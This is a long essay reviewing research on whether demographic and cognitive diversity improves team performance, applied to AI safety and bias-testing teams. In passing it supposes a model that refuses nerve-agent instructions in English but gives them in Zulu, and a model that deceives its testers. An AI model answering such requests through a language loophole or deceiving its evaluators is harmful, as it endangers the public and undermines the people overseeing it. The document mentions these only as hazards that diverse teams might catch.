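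More diversity also does not always mean less error. Diversity is much higher in the last row than in the second, but the group's guess is much worse. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) explains that diversity and average error depend on the same guesses, so a change that raises diversity usually changes the average error too. He criticises a lecture in which Page blamed the madness of crowds on like-minded people who are all wrong, though a crowd can be badly wrong even when its members disagree a great deal.

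Page acknowledges this in *The Diversity Bonus*, in a passage Romaniega quotes, warning that picking the three most diverse forecasters makes even less sense than picking the three most accurate. The theorem therefore supports looking for accurate colleagues who make different errors, which is much harder than looking for people who are simply different.

### Searching for better answers

Page's best-known result is about solving hard problems. Hong and Page (2004) report in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team chosen at random from a diverse pool of intelligent problem solvers can beat a team of the best individual performers. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found this claim in arguments for diversity in engineering and medicine, and in a brief to the US Supreme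 Court about the armed forces.

In an example adapted from Romaniega, three engineers are trying to improve a safeguard that has four possible designs, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100. Each engineer takes a design and either improves it or leaves it alone.

| Starting design | Value | Engineer 1 ends with | Engineer 2 ends with | Engineer 3 ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 25 | X | W | X |
| X | 50 | X | Y | X |
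| Y | 75 | Z | Y | Y |
| Z | 100 | Z | Z | Z |

Engineer 1 reaches an average value of 75 across the four starting points, and the others reach about 69 each. But if Engineer 1 starts with W, she gets only as far as X, and any number of copies of her would get stuck there too. Engineer 2 can turn X into Y, which Engineer 1 can then turn into Z. Engineers 2 and 3 together reach an average of 81, so Romaniega's claim that no team without Engineer 1 can outperform her in this example is wrong if performance means the average value.

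Page gives four conditions under which a random team will almost always win:

1. The problem is so hard that no single person always finds the best solution.
2. Everyone in the pool is competent, so each gets stuck in only a limited number of places.
3. For every solution except the best, somebody can find an improvement.
4. The teams are fairly large and come from a large pool.

The formal proof also assumes that everyone agrees on which solutions are better, that nobody ever makes a solution worse, that there is a single best performer, and that several copies of one person do no better than one.

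In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem and explained its proof with a die. Each number on the die stands for a problem solver, and number 1 is the best. A team chosen by fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six solvers. A team made up of the best fifty solvers from 10,000 rolls will be fifty copies of number 1.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the six different solvers together always find the best solution, while the fifty copies sometimes miss it. The "diverse" team wins because it contains everyone in the pool, including the best solver. Thompson concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring, because an employer can't clone job applicants.

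She also showed that the original theorem was false, because it allowed two solutions to be equally good. In her counterexample, the team can move back and forth between two tied solutions and never find the best one. Kuehn (2017) replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that her mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid. He thinks a tie-breaking rule would solve the problem. Romaniega answers that such a rule would only choose between the two tied solutions, without bringing the team any closer to the best one. The theorem does hold if somebody can always make a real improvement, but that assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion.

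Hong and Page's computer simulation is better evidence, because each team contains only a small part of the pool of problem solvers. Grim and colleagues repeated it with 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value from 1 to 100. Each solver had three different step lengths from 1 to 12 in a set order, which gives 1,320 possible solvers. It tried the steps in that order and moved whenever one led to a higher value. The members of each nine-solver team took turns until none could find a higher value.

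The random teams reached an average value of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best performers, and scored higher in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best performers were too alike. In one run, for example, all nine used steps of both 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck at the same points.

Thompson attributes the random teams' success to randomness, which often improves computer algorithms. Teams she chose to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than a typical random team. But under that measure, two solvers count as different if they use the same steps in a different order. Grim and colleagues built teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these beat the random teams. Variety of methods therefore explains the result better than randomness does, at least in this simulation.

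Grim and colleagues instead object that when the values are completely random, doing well on one problem doesn't make a solver more likely to do well on the next, so the "best" performers are merely lucky. They then made the problems smoother by giving neighbouring points similar values. Some solvers now did well on problem after problem, as real experts do, and teams of the best performers beat random teams, though only by a small margin (0.760 to 0.756 in one case). Random teams moved ahead again when there were more step lengths to choose from. Random selection also worked better for larger teams, while choosing the best performers worked better for smaller ones.

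The simulation suggests that variety helps most when a problem is new, many methods might work, and past success predicts little. Looking for ways to trick a new AI model may be such a problem, but checking the model against a list of known faults is less likely to be one. Page told Farrell that diversity adds nothing to simple routine work. His example was two people who can cut down ten and eight trees an hour separately, and eighteen together.

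Real teams also violate the assumption that nobody makes a solution worse. Romaniega lets one member of the diverse team make one solution worse, and ends the discussion when two members keep undoing each other's changes. He then proves the opposite theorem, that the team of able people, who never make a solution worse, outperforms the diverse team. He chose these assumptions to favour ability, much as Hong and Page's favour diversity, so his theorem mainly shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

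Members of a real team may not agree on what counts as an improvement. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, a paper accepted by *Philosophy of Science*, argues that models of scientific research assume scientists with the same evidence will agree on how good an approach is, when they often don't. At an AI company, one engineer may welcome a model that refuses more medical questions, while another thinks it has become less safe for patients who can't see a doctor.

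Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, repeated Hong and Page's work and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. This seems the fairest conclusion. The models give a good reason not to hire five people who would all get stuck in the same place, but an employer can't use them to decide how much ability to give up for diversity.

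### What social position lets people see

Philosophers of science have proposed a more social explanation called standpoint theory, which holds that people's position in society affects what they can easily learn about it. Sandra Harding, in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), argues that research should start from the lives of people with little power. Powerful people don't need to know how an institution treats those below them, while people who depend on the institution have to learn how it works.

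In Harding's view, people develop a standpoint by thinking critically about their situation, often together, so being a woman or being poor doesn't automatically bring this knowledge. Others can also learn to reason from that standpoint. She also wants researchers to examine their own social position as carefully as their data, a practice she calls strong objectivity.

Helen Longino argues in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that evidence supports a conclusion only with the help of background assumptions. Archaeologists who assumed that hunting by men drove human evolution saw chipped stones as hunting tools, while those who emphasised gathering by women saw the same stones as tools for preparing plants. If everybody in a field shares an assumption, nobody is likely to question it. Longino therefore wants scientific communities to include people with different assumptions, take criticism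 seriously and treat members as intellectual equals. Unlike Harding, she doesn't give special importance to the perspective of people with little power.

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system that treats missed appointments as a sign that someone isn't looking for work. Even if the appointment data is accurate, someone who has lived on benefits may see at once that this assumption is mistaken, because she remembers missing appointments when she couldn't pay the bus fare.

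Critics object that members of a group don't share a single experience. A female barrister and a female cleaner may have very different dealings with a benefits office. Critics also ask how Harding can prefer one standpoint if every view of society is partial, a problem the philosopher Louise Antony called the bias paradox. The paradox is less serious for a team looking for faults in an AI system, because the woman who remembers the bus fare only has to suggest where to look. Her colleagues can then check whether the system makes the mistake.

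Being disadvantaged can also make a problem harder to see. A woman rejected by a hiring program sees only her own rejection, which could have many causes. The company running the program has thousands of applications and can compare how the program treats men and women. Someone who has experienced disadvantage may think to make this comparison, but making it requires access to the applications and statistical skill.

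There is also a practical difficulty, because joining an AI company changes a person's position. She keeps her memories, but she now has a good salary, perhaps some shares, and colleagues who want the product to succeed. If standpoint matters as much as Harding thinks, a company would also need to keep listening to people who don't work for it.

### Discussion and dissent

Knowledge helps a team only if the members who have it share it and the others take it in. In *Work group diversity and group performance*, Van Knippenberg, De Dreu and Homan (2004) call this elaboration, meaning in-depth thinking by the group about information relevant to its task. In *When and How Diversity Benefits Teams*, Kearney and colleagues (2009) say it includes exchanging, discussing and combining ideas, knowledge and perspectives.

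Disagreement can help a group notice problems even when the dissenter is wrong. In the journal Small Group Research, Meyer and colleagues describe how opposing positions keep a group from agreeing too quickly and make its members think harder as they try to understand one another. If one engineer doubts that a test is realistic, the others have to explain why they trust it, and they may find a fault she hadn't thought of.

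But differences can also make people listen less. Social categorisation, or sorting people into groups, often "us" and "them", can lead team members to trust and like their own group more. In the model by van Knippenberg and colleagues, this bias disrupts elaboration. A diverse team can therefore have more knowledge than a uniform one but make less use of it.

In the speech example, if the two Bs mention only half of the failures they notice, the mixed team's chance of missing the failure rises from 12% to 36%. If tension makes everyone on the mixed team less willing to speak, the team's advantage shrinks further. If they mention less than about a third of what they notice, the mixed team does worse than five As who always speak up.

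Van Knippenberg and colleagues propose assuming that every kind of difference within a team can both help and harm it. Researchers had once hoped to separate differences in information, which were supposed to help a team, from demographic differences, which were supposed to harm it. According to Meyer and colleagues, the evidence did not support this division. The newer assumption is plausible, since engineers and lawyers can form hostile camps as easily as two nationalities can.

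How a manager runs the team should therefore affect the result. Page adds that a diverse team is less likely to do well if its members don't believe diversity is valuable. This claim could be used to excuse any failure, because someone can always say the members didn't believe enough. To test it fairly, researchers have to measure those beliefs before they know how the team performed.

### Demographic difference as a stand-in

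All of these explanations require team members to differ in what they know, how they think, what mistakes they make or what they are willing to question. Demographic differences are at best an indirect sign of these differences. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, which announced Hong and Page's result in 2004, explained that diversity in the study meant differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them, not necessarily differences in race, gender or age.

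Page argues that the two kinds of diversity are distinct but often go together, because people draw on their lives when they reason. That is reasonable, but the benefit depends on how closely they go together. Suppose that a team with three As has two vacancies, and that 30% of the candidates from one demographic group are type B, compared with 10% from another. The managers could fill the vacancies in three ways:

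| New members | Chance that the team misses the failure |
|---|---|
| Two people from the group with 10% type B | 53% |
| Two people from the group with 30% type B | 41% |
| Two people whom the managers know to be type B | 12% |

Hiring by demographic group helps in this example, but asking candidates whether they speak the dialect helps far more. Demographic differences are more useful when managers don't know what to ask, as is often true of a hazard nobody has noticed yet. Even then, a group good at noticing one hazard may be no better than anyone else at noticing the next.

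Recruitment can further weaken the connection between a team's demographic mix and differences in how its members think. An AI company may hire men and women from several countries who all took similar courses, read the same papers and passed the same interview. They may differ much less in how they think about AI than men and women, or people from those countries, do in general. This is a serious possibility because so many AI researchers hold advanced degrees.

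Visible differences can cause trouble in a team without bringing any new knowledge. Colleagues can see each other's sex and approximate age at once, and this social categorisation may split them into camps even if they all know the same things. Professional background is also only a stand-in for different knowledge, but it is usually a closer one than sex or age, because a doctor's training covers things that an engineer doesn't learn.

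The standpoint argument depends least on education. A black engineer and a white engineer with identical degrees may have had very different experiences with the police, and those experiences could matter when they test a system for predicting crime. But they are little help in judging whether a chatbot gives good tax advice. Whether a demographic difference helps a team notice a hazard has to be judged separately for each hazard.

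### Harms to some people and dangers to everyone

The case for demographic diversity is stronger for AI harms that affect particular groups, such as a speech system failing on one dialect, than for dangers that threaten nearly everyone, such as biological weapons or a loss of human control.

People in the affected group are more likely to know about such a harm from experience. A developer outside the group may never experience it, and could use the speech system every day without finding a fault. These differences in knowledge and social position each give a team good reason to include people from the group, or at least consult them.

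Nobody has experience of losing control of a highly capable AI system, so the relevant knowledge comes mainly from work and study. A virologist can recognise a dangerous step in a set of laboratory instructions, and a security specialist can see how a program might copy itself to another computer. For these dangers, a team of AI engineers would probably gain more from adding people from other professions than from changing its mix of men and women.

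Social position could still affect how people see dangers that threaten everyone, but the part of it that matters may be financial. Someone whose shares will be worth millions if a model is released on time has more reason to assume its tests are good enough than an outsider does, whatever the outsider's gender or nationality.

Less correlated errors, a wider search and better discussion could help with both kinds of harm. A team estimating the chance that a model will deceive its testers benefits from members who make different mistakes, just as a team estimating a model's error rate on a dialect does. But if everyone on the team learned about deception from the same few researchers, they may share the same mistakes even if they were born in different countries. Adding someone trained in a different tradition of AI research could then make the team's errors less correlated than adding someone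 of a different nationality would.

The two kinds of harm can also overlap. Suppose a model refuses to explain in English how to make a nerve agent but answers the same question in Zulu. Anyone with translation software could exploit the fault, so it also endangers people who don't speak Zulu. A Zulu speaker on the team might well be the first to find it.

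## What studies of teams have found about diversity and decisions

In studies of teams outside AI, a team's diversity barely predicts its performance. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. They searched in 13 languages and found 615 reports with 2,638 usable results, on teams ranging from company executives to professional footballers. They announced in advance that they would treat a correlation below 0.1 as too small to matter.

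| Kind of diversity | Average correlation with performance | Variation in common | Chance that the more diverse of two teams performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.014 | 0.02% | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | 0.020 | 0.04% | 50.6% |
| Job-related | 0.042 | 0.18% | 51.3% |

The last two columns are calculated from the correlations, and the final one assumes that diversity and performance both follow a bell curve. Someone who always picked the more demographically diverse team as the better performer would be right barely more often than by tossing a coin. These averages are tiny, but they draw on so many results that they are probably above zero, though only just for demographic diversity. When Wallrich and colleagues left out 23 papers that contained reporting errors, the demographic average no longer met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

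Individual results vary widely around the averages. About 80% of the true correlations between demographic diversity and team performance should lie between −0.178 and 0.205. If they follow a bell curve, roughly 54% are positive and 46% negative. The more diverse of two teams performs better 57% of the time at the top of the range and 44% of the time at the bottom. A manager therefore can't tell from the average whether diversity will help, hurt or make no difference to her own team. Most of this variation was between results from the same sample of teams, so the results seem to depend a lot on which difference researchers look at and what they count as performance.

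Differences in nationality, gender, degree subject, job function and length of service had small positive correlations with team performance. The average correlations for age, ethnicity, level of education and personal values were not distinguishable from zero. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that the first set of differences mostly reflects differences in knowledge. Gender doesn't fit that explanation well, and they speculate that companies with more women may be better at finding talent. If so, the women would improve the team because they are good at their jobs, not because the team is mixed.

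Research and development teams are the closest match to an AI laboratory. Across all kinds of diversity, their average correlation was 0.058, compared with 0.020 for other teams, but even the larger figure accounts for only 0.3% of the variation. Job-related diversity accounted for most of the gap between the two groups. Complex and creative tasks also strengthened the link for job-related and cognitive diversity, but not for demographic diversity. This fits the case for adding people from other professions to an AI team.

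### How far the averages can be trusted

The published results may be slightly too favourable. Significantly negative results for demographic diversity appeared only about a third as often as Wallrich and colleagues' statistical model predicted, perhaps because researchers or journals were reluctant to publish them. Studies designed to test an effect of diversity also found stronger links than studies that recorded it for another reason.

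People's opinions of a team may distort the results in the other direction. When Wallrich and colleagues used only objective measures of performance, the correlation for demographic diversity rose from 0.014 to 0.025, while the one for job-related diversity fell from 0.042 to 0.025. Neither change was statistically significant, but if the pattern is real, people slightly underrate demographically mixed teams and overrate teams with a mix of professions.

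Nearly all the results are correlations, so they don't show what caused what. A successful company can afford to recruit more widely, so diversity and success would be correlated even if diversity had no effect. Experiments avoid this problem, but they are rare and mostly take place in artificial settings.

Most studies also assume that each increase in diversity has the same effect. The most common measure, the Blau index, is the chance that two members picked at random (possibly the same person twice) belong to different groups. Raising the share of women from 0% to 10% lifts the index from 0 to 0.18, but raising it from 40% to 50% lifts the index only from 0.48 to 0.50. The index therefore gives most weight to the first few women, which fits the idea that the first person with new knowledge helps most. It would still miss a benefit that disappears when a team becomes too diverse. Of 534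 English-language reports, 33 tested for a curved relationship, and only one of those properly checked whether performance turned downwards.

A bigger limitation is that these studies rarely measure whether teams notice hazards. Nearly half of the studies concern management teams, mostly top executives, and many of these judge the team by its company's finances. A team that found a fault and delayed a product could easily score worse by that measure, and preventing one serious accident in ten years would hardly affect the score. Only 9% of the results on demographic diversity concern race or ethnicity, so the average mostly reflects gender and age.

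### Company profits

The consultancy McKinsey has reported much larger effects. For a 2015 report, it divided 366 companies into quarters by the diversity of their leaders. In the most ethnically diverse quarter, 58% of companies had profits above the median for their industry and country, compared with 43% in the least diverse quarter. McKinsey described the most diverse quarter as 35% more likely to outperform. For gender diversity, the shares were 54% and 47%, a relative difference of 15%. In its 2023 report, McKinsey gave a figure of 39% for both ethnic and gender diversity.

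In 2024, Jeremiah Green and John Hand, two accounting researchers, tried to reproduce McKinsey's results on ethnicity. McKinsey did not give them its data, so they collected their own on the large American companies in the S&P 500 share index. They found no statistically significant link between the ethnic diversity of executives and the chance of above-median profits. They also found none for five other measures, including sales growth and returns to shareholders.

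They also pointed out that McKinsey compared the make-up of each leadership team with profits from earlier years. Leaders can't have caused profits made before they arrived, but a profitable company may have found it easier to recruit diverse leaders. McKinsey has stood by its findings, though its reports warn that correlation doesn't prove causation.

Green and Hand studied different companies from McKinsey, and a real effect can fail to reach significance, so their result alone does not prove McKinsey wrong. The meta-analysis, however, makes the McKinsey figures harder to believe. A gap between 58% and 43% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15, if diversity and profits both follow a bell curve. Wallrich and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.011 between the diversity of top teams and their companies' financial results. That average covers every kind of diversity, so the comparison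 is rough, but a more than tenfold difference is hard to explain away. McKinsey's profit figures are therefore not a good enough reason for an AI company to diversify its leadership.

### Whether good and bad effects cancel out

An average near zero could result from two strong effects that cancel out within each team. In the model by van Knippenberg and colleagues, differences give a team more to think through but can also split it into camps. For example, if diversity has a correlation of 0.3 with thorough discussion, and thorough discussion has a correlation of 0.3 with performance, that path contributes 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If diversity also has a correlation of 0.3 with division into camps, and division has a correlation of −0.3 with performance, the second path contributes −0.09, and the total is zero. A manager who prevented the camps from forming would keep the benefit of the more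 thorough discussion.

If this is what happens, diverse teams should discuss more thoroughly and also be more divided. Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor, in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, looked for both effects in 218 studies of 37,192 teams and found neither. Across six kinds of diversity, the correlations with division ran from −0.03 to 0.06, and those with discussion from −0.07 to 0.05. The only significant link in their full model was that ethnically diverse teams shared slightly less information.

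Division into camps clearly hurt teams. It had a correlation of −0.58 with thorough discussion and about −0.3 with performance. But the more diverse teams in these studies were hardly more likely to be divided.

Traylor, Dinh and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion in *It's about the process, not the product*, which drew on 406 results on 38,304 teams. They found more division in demographically diverse teams. The two groups of researchers chose their studies and measures differently, which may explain the disagreement. Traylor and colleagues also found no support for a link between demographic diversity and thorough discussion. On this evidence, the harm the model predicts from demographic differences may be real, but the benefit it predicts doesn't appear on average.

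The measurements behind both analyses are fairly crude. Few studies asked directly about camps, so Reineke and colleagues used stand-ins such as low cohesion or commitment. Their figure for ethnic diversity and discussion comes from only seven studies. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues, 2025) examined 172 studies published since 2004. Many of the researchers behind those studies accepted that the two processes affect each other but did not measure them in a way that matched the theory, and most did not track how the processes changed over time.

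The studies in that review had 85 teams on average. A study of that size can reliably detect a correlation of about 0.3, but detecting one of 0.014 would take roughly 40,000 teams. Single studies that find a clear benefit or harm from diversity should therefore carry little weight, unless the effect in that setting is many times the average.

Teams may split into camps more easily when several differences coincide, for example when the engineers are all young men and the lawyers are all older women. Researchers call this kind of division a faultline. Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues pooled 168 studies of 24,953 teams and found that dormant faultlines, divisions in a team's makeup that members don't act on, had no direct link with performance. The harm came when members began to treat the division as real. Once the analysis accounted for that, dormant faultlines had some positive effects. Managers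 therefore have reason to watch how team members treat one another, and to avoid assigning all the lawyers to one side of an argument and all the engineers to the other.

The effect of diversity on team performance depends somewhat on context, but not enough to support the claim that diversity generally improves performance. In *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*, Joshi and Roh analysed 8,757 teams and found that very small effects doubled or tripled after accounting for industry, occupation and type of team. Even tripled, a correlation of 0.014 would be only 0.042. Wallrich and colleagues also wanted to test whether diverse teams do better when members value diversity or feel safe to speak up, but too few studies had recorded either. Page's claim that a team has to believe in diversity to benefit from it therefore remains largely untested.

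### A mixed jury

Experiments can measure more directly what a group notices. Sommers (2006) recruited 200 people in Michigan, most of them while they were on jury duty, and formed 29 juries of six. Fourteen juries were all White, and fifteen had four White and two Black members. The jurors watched a 30-minute video about the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault, then had up to an hour to reach a verdict. Sommers filmed the discussions, and assistants counted how many of 46 facts from the case each jury mentioned.

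| Average per jury | Mixed juries | All-White juries |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 51 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Facts mentioned | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| False statements about the case | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Pieces of missing evidence pointed out | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Race-related issues raised | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Mentioning missing evidence, such as fingerprints, is the measure most like noticing a hazard, because jurors had to think of something nobody had shown them. The difference between mixed and all-White juries on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference in false statements is more convincing, because mixed juries made fewer mistakes even though they talked for longer, and they left fewer mistakes uncorrected. Mixed juries also mentioned more facts, but this was partly because of the extra time, and all-White juries mentioned slightly more facts per minute.

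The Black jurors' knowledge explains little of this. Black jurors raised more issues to do with race, but most of the other differences came from White jurors in mixed groups, who each introduced 5.3 facts and made 0.7 false statements on average, compared with 4.3 and 1.2 for White jurors in all-White groups. Even before the discussion, 34% of White jurors in mixed groups favoured a guilty verdict in private votes, compared with 51% of those in all-White groups.

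Sommers suspects that the White jurors paid closer attention because they wanted to avoid being prejudiced. That explanation fits a trial with a Black defendant much better than a meeting about whether a chatbot can help someone make a virus. In 2008 Sommers and two colleagues found that White students who expected to discuss a race-related subject in a racially mixed group understood the background reading better. This supports the explanation, but again for a subject where race matters.

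The experiment can't show that mixed juries reach better verdicts. Only one jury convicted, while sixteen acquitted and twelve failed to agree within the hour. The sample was also small, and the assistants who counted the facts and errors could see who was on each jury, though they didn't know what Sommers expected to find.

Real trials provide stronger evidence that a jury's make-up affects what it decides. Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson (2012) compared trials in Florida, where chance largely determines who is in the pool of potential jurors. Juries picked from all-White pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than White defendants, but the gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person. Nobody knows which defendants were guilty, so this shows more equal treatment rather than greater accuracy. Equal treatment is a large part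 of what an AI company worried about discrimination wants to achieve.

### Outsiders, markets and collective intelligence

Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale (2009) studied differences in club membership rather than race. They asked members of fraternities and sororities, the social clubs at American universities, to solve a murder mystery. Three people from the same club began the discussion. According to the Kellogg School of Management (2009), a fourth person joined about five minutes later, either from their club or from another. Groups with an outsider named the right culprit about 60% of the time, compared with 29% for groups without one.

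The outsiders' presence seems to have made the original members uneasy, especially those who agreed with a stranger against their friends, and so they examined the evidence more carefully. The outsiders did not bring better ideas, but Liljenquist told BYU News that the discomfort led to a better process. Groups with an outsider did better, yet they were less confident in their answer and thought they had worked together less well. A company that asks its staff how well their teams work could therefore underrate the diverse ones.

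Expecting to meet an outsider may be enough to make people prepare better. Oklahoma State University's *Diversity pays* describes an experiment in which 186 Democrats and Republicans read a murder mystery and wrote down who they thought the murderer was. The researchers told each participant that the partner they would meet disagreed with them. Those who expected a partner from the other party prepared more thoroughly than those who expected one from their own.

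In a less encouraging field experiment, some schools received new staff with the same educational background as the existing team, and others received staff with a different one. Teams with a newcomer reflected on their work more than teams without one. The increase was about the same for both kinds of newcomer, so perhaps any newcomer prompts reflection, whatever their background. Existing staff rated the more unusual newcomers as less competent and cooperative, though those newcomers performed just as well.

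If the benefit comes from unfamiliarity, it should fade as people get to know each other. Wallrich and colleagues found no systematic difference between new and long-standing teams, so there is no sign of a large early benefit that later wears off. The murder-mystery tasks had a known answer and lasted less than an afternoon, so they are weak evidence about colleagues who have worked together for years.

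Sheen Levine and colleagues (2014) tested whether diversity makes errors less alike. They ran small experimental share markets in Texas and Singapore, where traders could work out what each share was worth. In some markets all the traders had the same ethnicity, and in others they were mixed. Traders saw one another beforehand but couldn't talk while trading. Prices in the mixed markets were 58% closer to the true values. Traders in the uniform markets were more willing to accept prices that were too high, apparently because they trusted the judgment of people who looked like them.

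This is the most direct evidence here for the theory of correlated errors. The effect only requires people from different backgrounds to be a little less ready to assume that the others are right, even if they all know the same things. But traders lose money when they copy someone else's mistake, while engineers usually lose nothing by accepting a colleague's optimistic test result.

Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) tested whether some groups are generally better at thinking than others. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, which the team took as a sign of "collective intelligence". A group's collective intelligence was only weakly related to its members' average intelligence. Groups did better when their members took turns speaking and were good at reading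 emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher on the emotion-reading test.

This finding concerned the number of women, so it would favour an all-female group over a mixed one, although people often quote it as evidence for diversity. It is also disputed. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several such studies and found little support for a general ability of groups. That year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that the number of women had no effect. Woolley and her co-authors replied in 2021 with data on 1,356 groups, which again supported collective intelligence and the importance of how members work together. Even if they are right, an employer could act on the finding by choosing people who listen well,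 whatever their gender.

### Real and assigned dissent

An organisation that can't change who is on a team can still assign someone to disagree, usually by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred option whatever they really think. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who sincerely held a minority view prompted the rest of their group to produce more and better solutions than devil's advocates did. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

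In a 2002 study, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers in groups of three, which had to make a decision and could ask for further information. When all three members preferred the same option, they mostly asked for information that supported it. A member who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than an appointed devil's advocate did. This suggests that an engineer who really thinks a model is unsafe would do more to reduce bias in a company's release decision than someone assigned to argue against the release.

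In 2006 Schulz-Hardt's team showed that dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. They asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates, and divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began with different preferences chose the best candidate more often, even if all of those preferences were wrong, and did better still if one member already favoured the right candidate. Groups that disagreed talked more intensively, which brought out more of what each person knew.

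This is better evidence for diversity of opinion than for demographic diversity. Two engineers may agree or disagree about whether a model is ready, regardless of how similar their ages, nationalities or education are.

### Scientists and inventors

Studies of scientists are useful because researchers can measure both the quality and the topic of a team's work. Yang Yang and colleagues (2022) analysed 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000. Papers by mixed-gender teams combined earlier work in more unusual ways than papers by same-gender teams of equal size, and were more likely to be among the most cited. The advantage grew with team size, and larger mixed teams were about 15% more likely to write a highly cited paper. The advantage remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientists in different teams.

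A 15% advantage is small in absolute terms. If 5% of papers by same-gender teams are highly cited, then about 5.7% of papers by mixed teams are. If mixed teams wrote half of all papers, the correlation between having a mixed team and being highly cited would be about 0.016, almost the same as Wallrich and colleagues' average for demographic diversity. Such an advantage could be valuable to medicine over millions of papers, but nobody would notice it in a single laboratory. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a team with more contacts may attract more of them.

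Bas Hofstra and colleagues (2020) studied about 1.2 million people who earned doctorates in the United States between 1977 and 2015, and looked for theses that linked two scientific concepts for the first time. Students whose gender or ethnicity was under-represented in their field made more of these new links, but other scientists used their links less often. Their work was also less likely to lead to a successful academic career than equally influential work by other students. The study looked at individuals rather than teams, and a new link isn't necessarily a good one. Still, the result suggests that an organisation could hire people who notice different things but gain little because it ignores their ideas.

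The clearest effect is on what people choose to study. Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson (2021) used text analysis to identify which American biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010 focused on women's health. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to produce one. The difference appeared across decades and research areas, so women going into gynaecology doesn't fully explain it. Koning and colleagues estimate that thousands of inventions for women were never made because so few inventors were women.

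The patent study doesn't show that the women's inventions were better. A team of men might have produced equally good treatments for the same conditions if it had thought of working on them. But people often miss harms to a particular group because they don't look for them, as when nobody tests a speech system on a dialect. The patent study is therefore more relevant to noticing such harms than the averages for performance are. It gives less reason to expect that women would be quicker to notice a danger that threatens everyone equally.

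Women who already cared about women's health may have been more likely to become biomedical inventors, and employers may have steered women towards women's health projects. In either case, hiring women at random would have a smaller effect than 35%. That figure also compares all-female teams with all-male ones, so it doesn't show how much adding one woman to an all-male team changes what it works on.

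## What studies of AI developers have found

Only one sizeable experiment appears to have tested whether the people who write an AI program affect how biased it is. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked roughly 400 machine-learning engineers, each working alone, to write programs that predict people's mathematics scores from the sort of facts found on a job application.

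### An experiment with 400 engineers

The engineers trained their programs on the results of a real mathematics test that adults in many countries had taken. The programs then each predicted the scores of 20,000 other people who had taken the test, making 8.2 million predictions in all, so Cowgill and colleagues could compare every prediction with the true score. They also entered some people twice, changing only the gender, to see whether the predicted score changed.

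About four in five of the engineers were students in a machine-learning course at a large research university, who did the task as graded homework. Nearly a third of these students had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company. The other engineers were freelancers with an average of almost four years' experience.

A computer randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group got data that represented the population. The other three got what Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call a "dataset of convenience" in *Biased Programmers?*, their registration of the trial. The people in that dataset fitted the stereotype about who is good at mathematics, so it was skewed against women.

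A program is biased on this task if it consistently predicts scores that are too low for women, and it has high variance if its predictions scatter widely around the true scores.

| What the group received | Result |
|---|---|
| Skewed data | The comparison group |
| Representative data | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Skewed data and a reminder that AI can be biased | Better accuracy, mainly from lower variance |
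| Skewed data, the reminder and a short technical guide to correcting the skew | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of the reminder group |

Skewed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with representative data worked more hours and responded more to the rewards for accuracy, which Cowgill and colleagues also varied at random. An extra hour of work probably achieves more when the data is good.

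The reminder to think about bias is also evidence on whether developers must pay attention to safety, though bias is only one kind of harm. Engineers who received it wrote more accurate programs, but the improvement did not come from reducing bias. Engineers who understood how to correct the bias did reduce it. They may have been better programmers to begin with, since the study did not randomly assign who had this understanding. Still, the result suggests that a company gains little from telling its staff to worry about a problem unless they also learn how to fix it.

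### Whose programs were biased

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. They also found no such evidence for engineers who scored low on a test of unconscious bias about gender and careers.

The study compared about 116 women, 29% of the engineers, with 284 men. A sample of that size would usually detect a difference of a third of the typical spread between engineers. Only about 20 engineers, or 5%, were Black or Latino, so a difference for that group would have to be about twice as large to be detected as reliably. The study therefore makes a big advantage for women unlikely, but it provides very little evidence about Black and Latino engineers.

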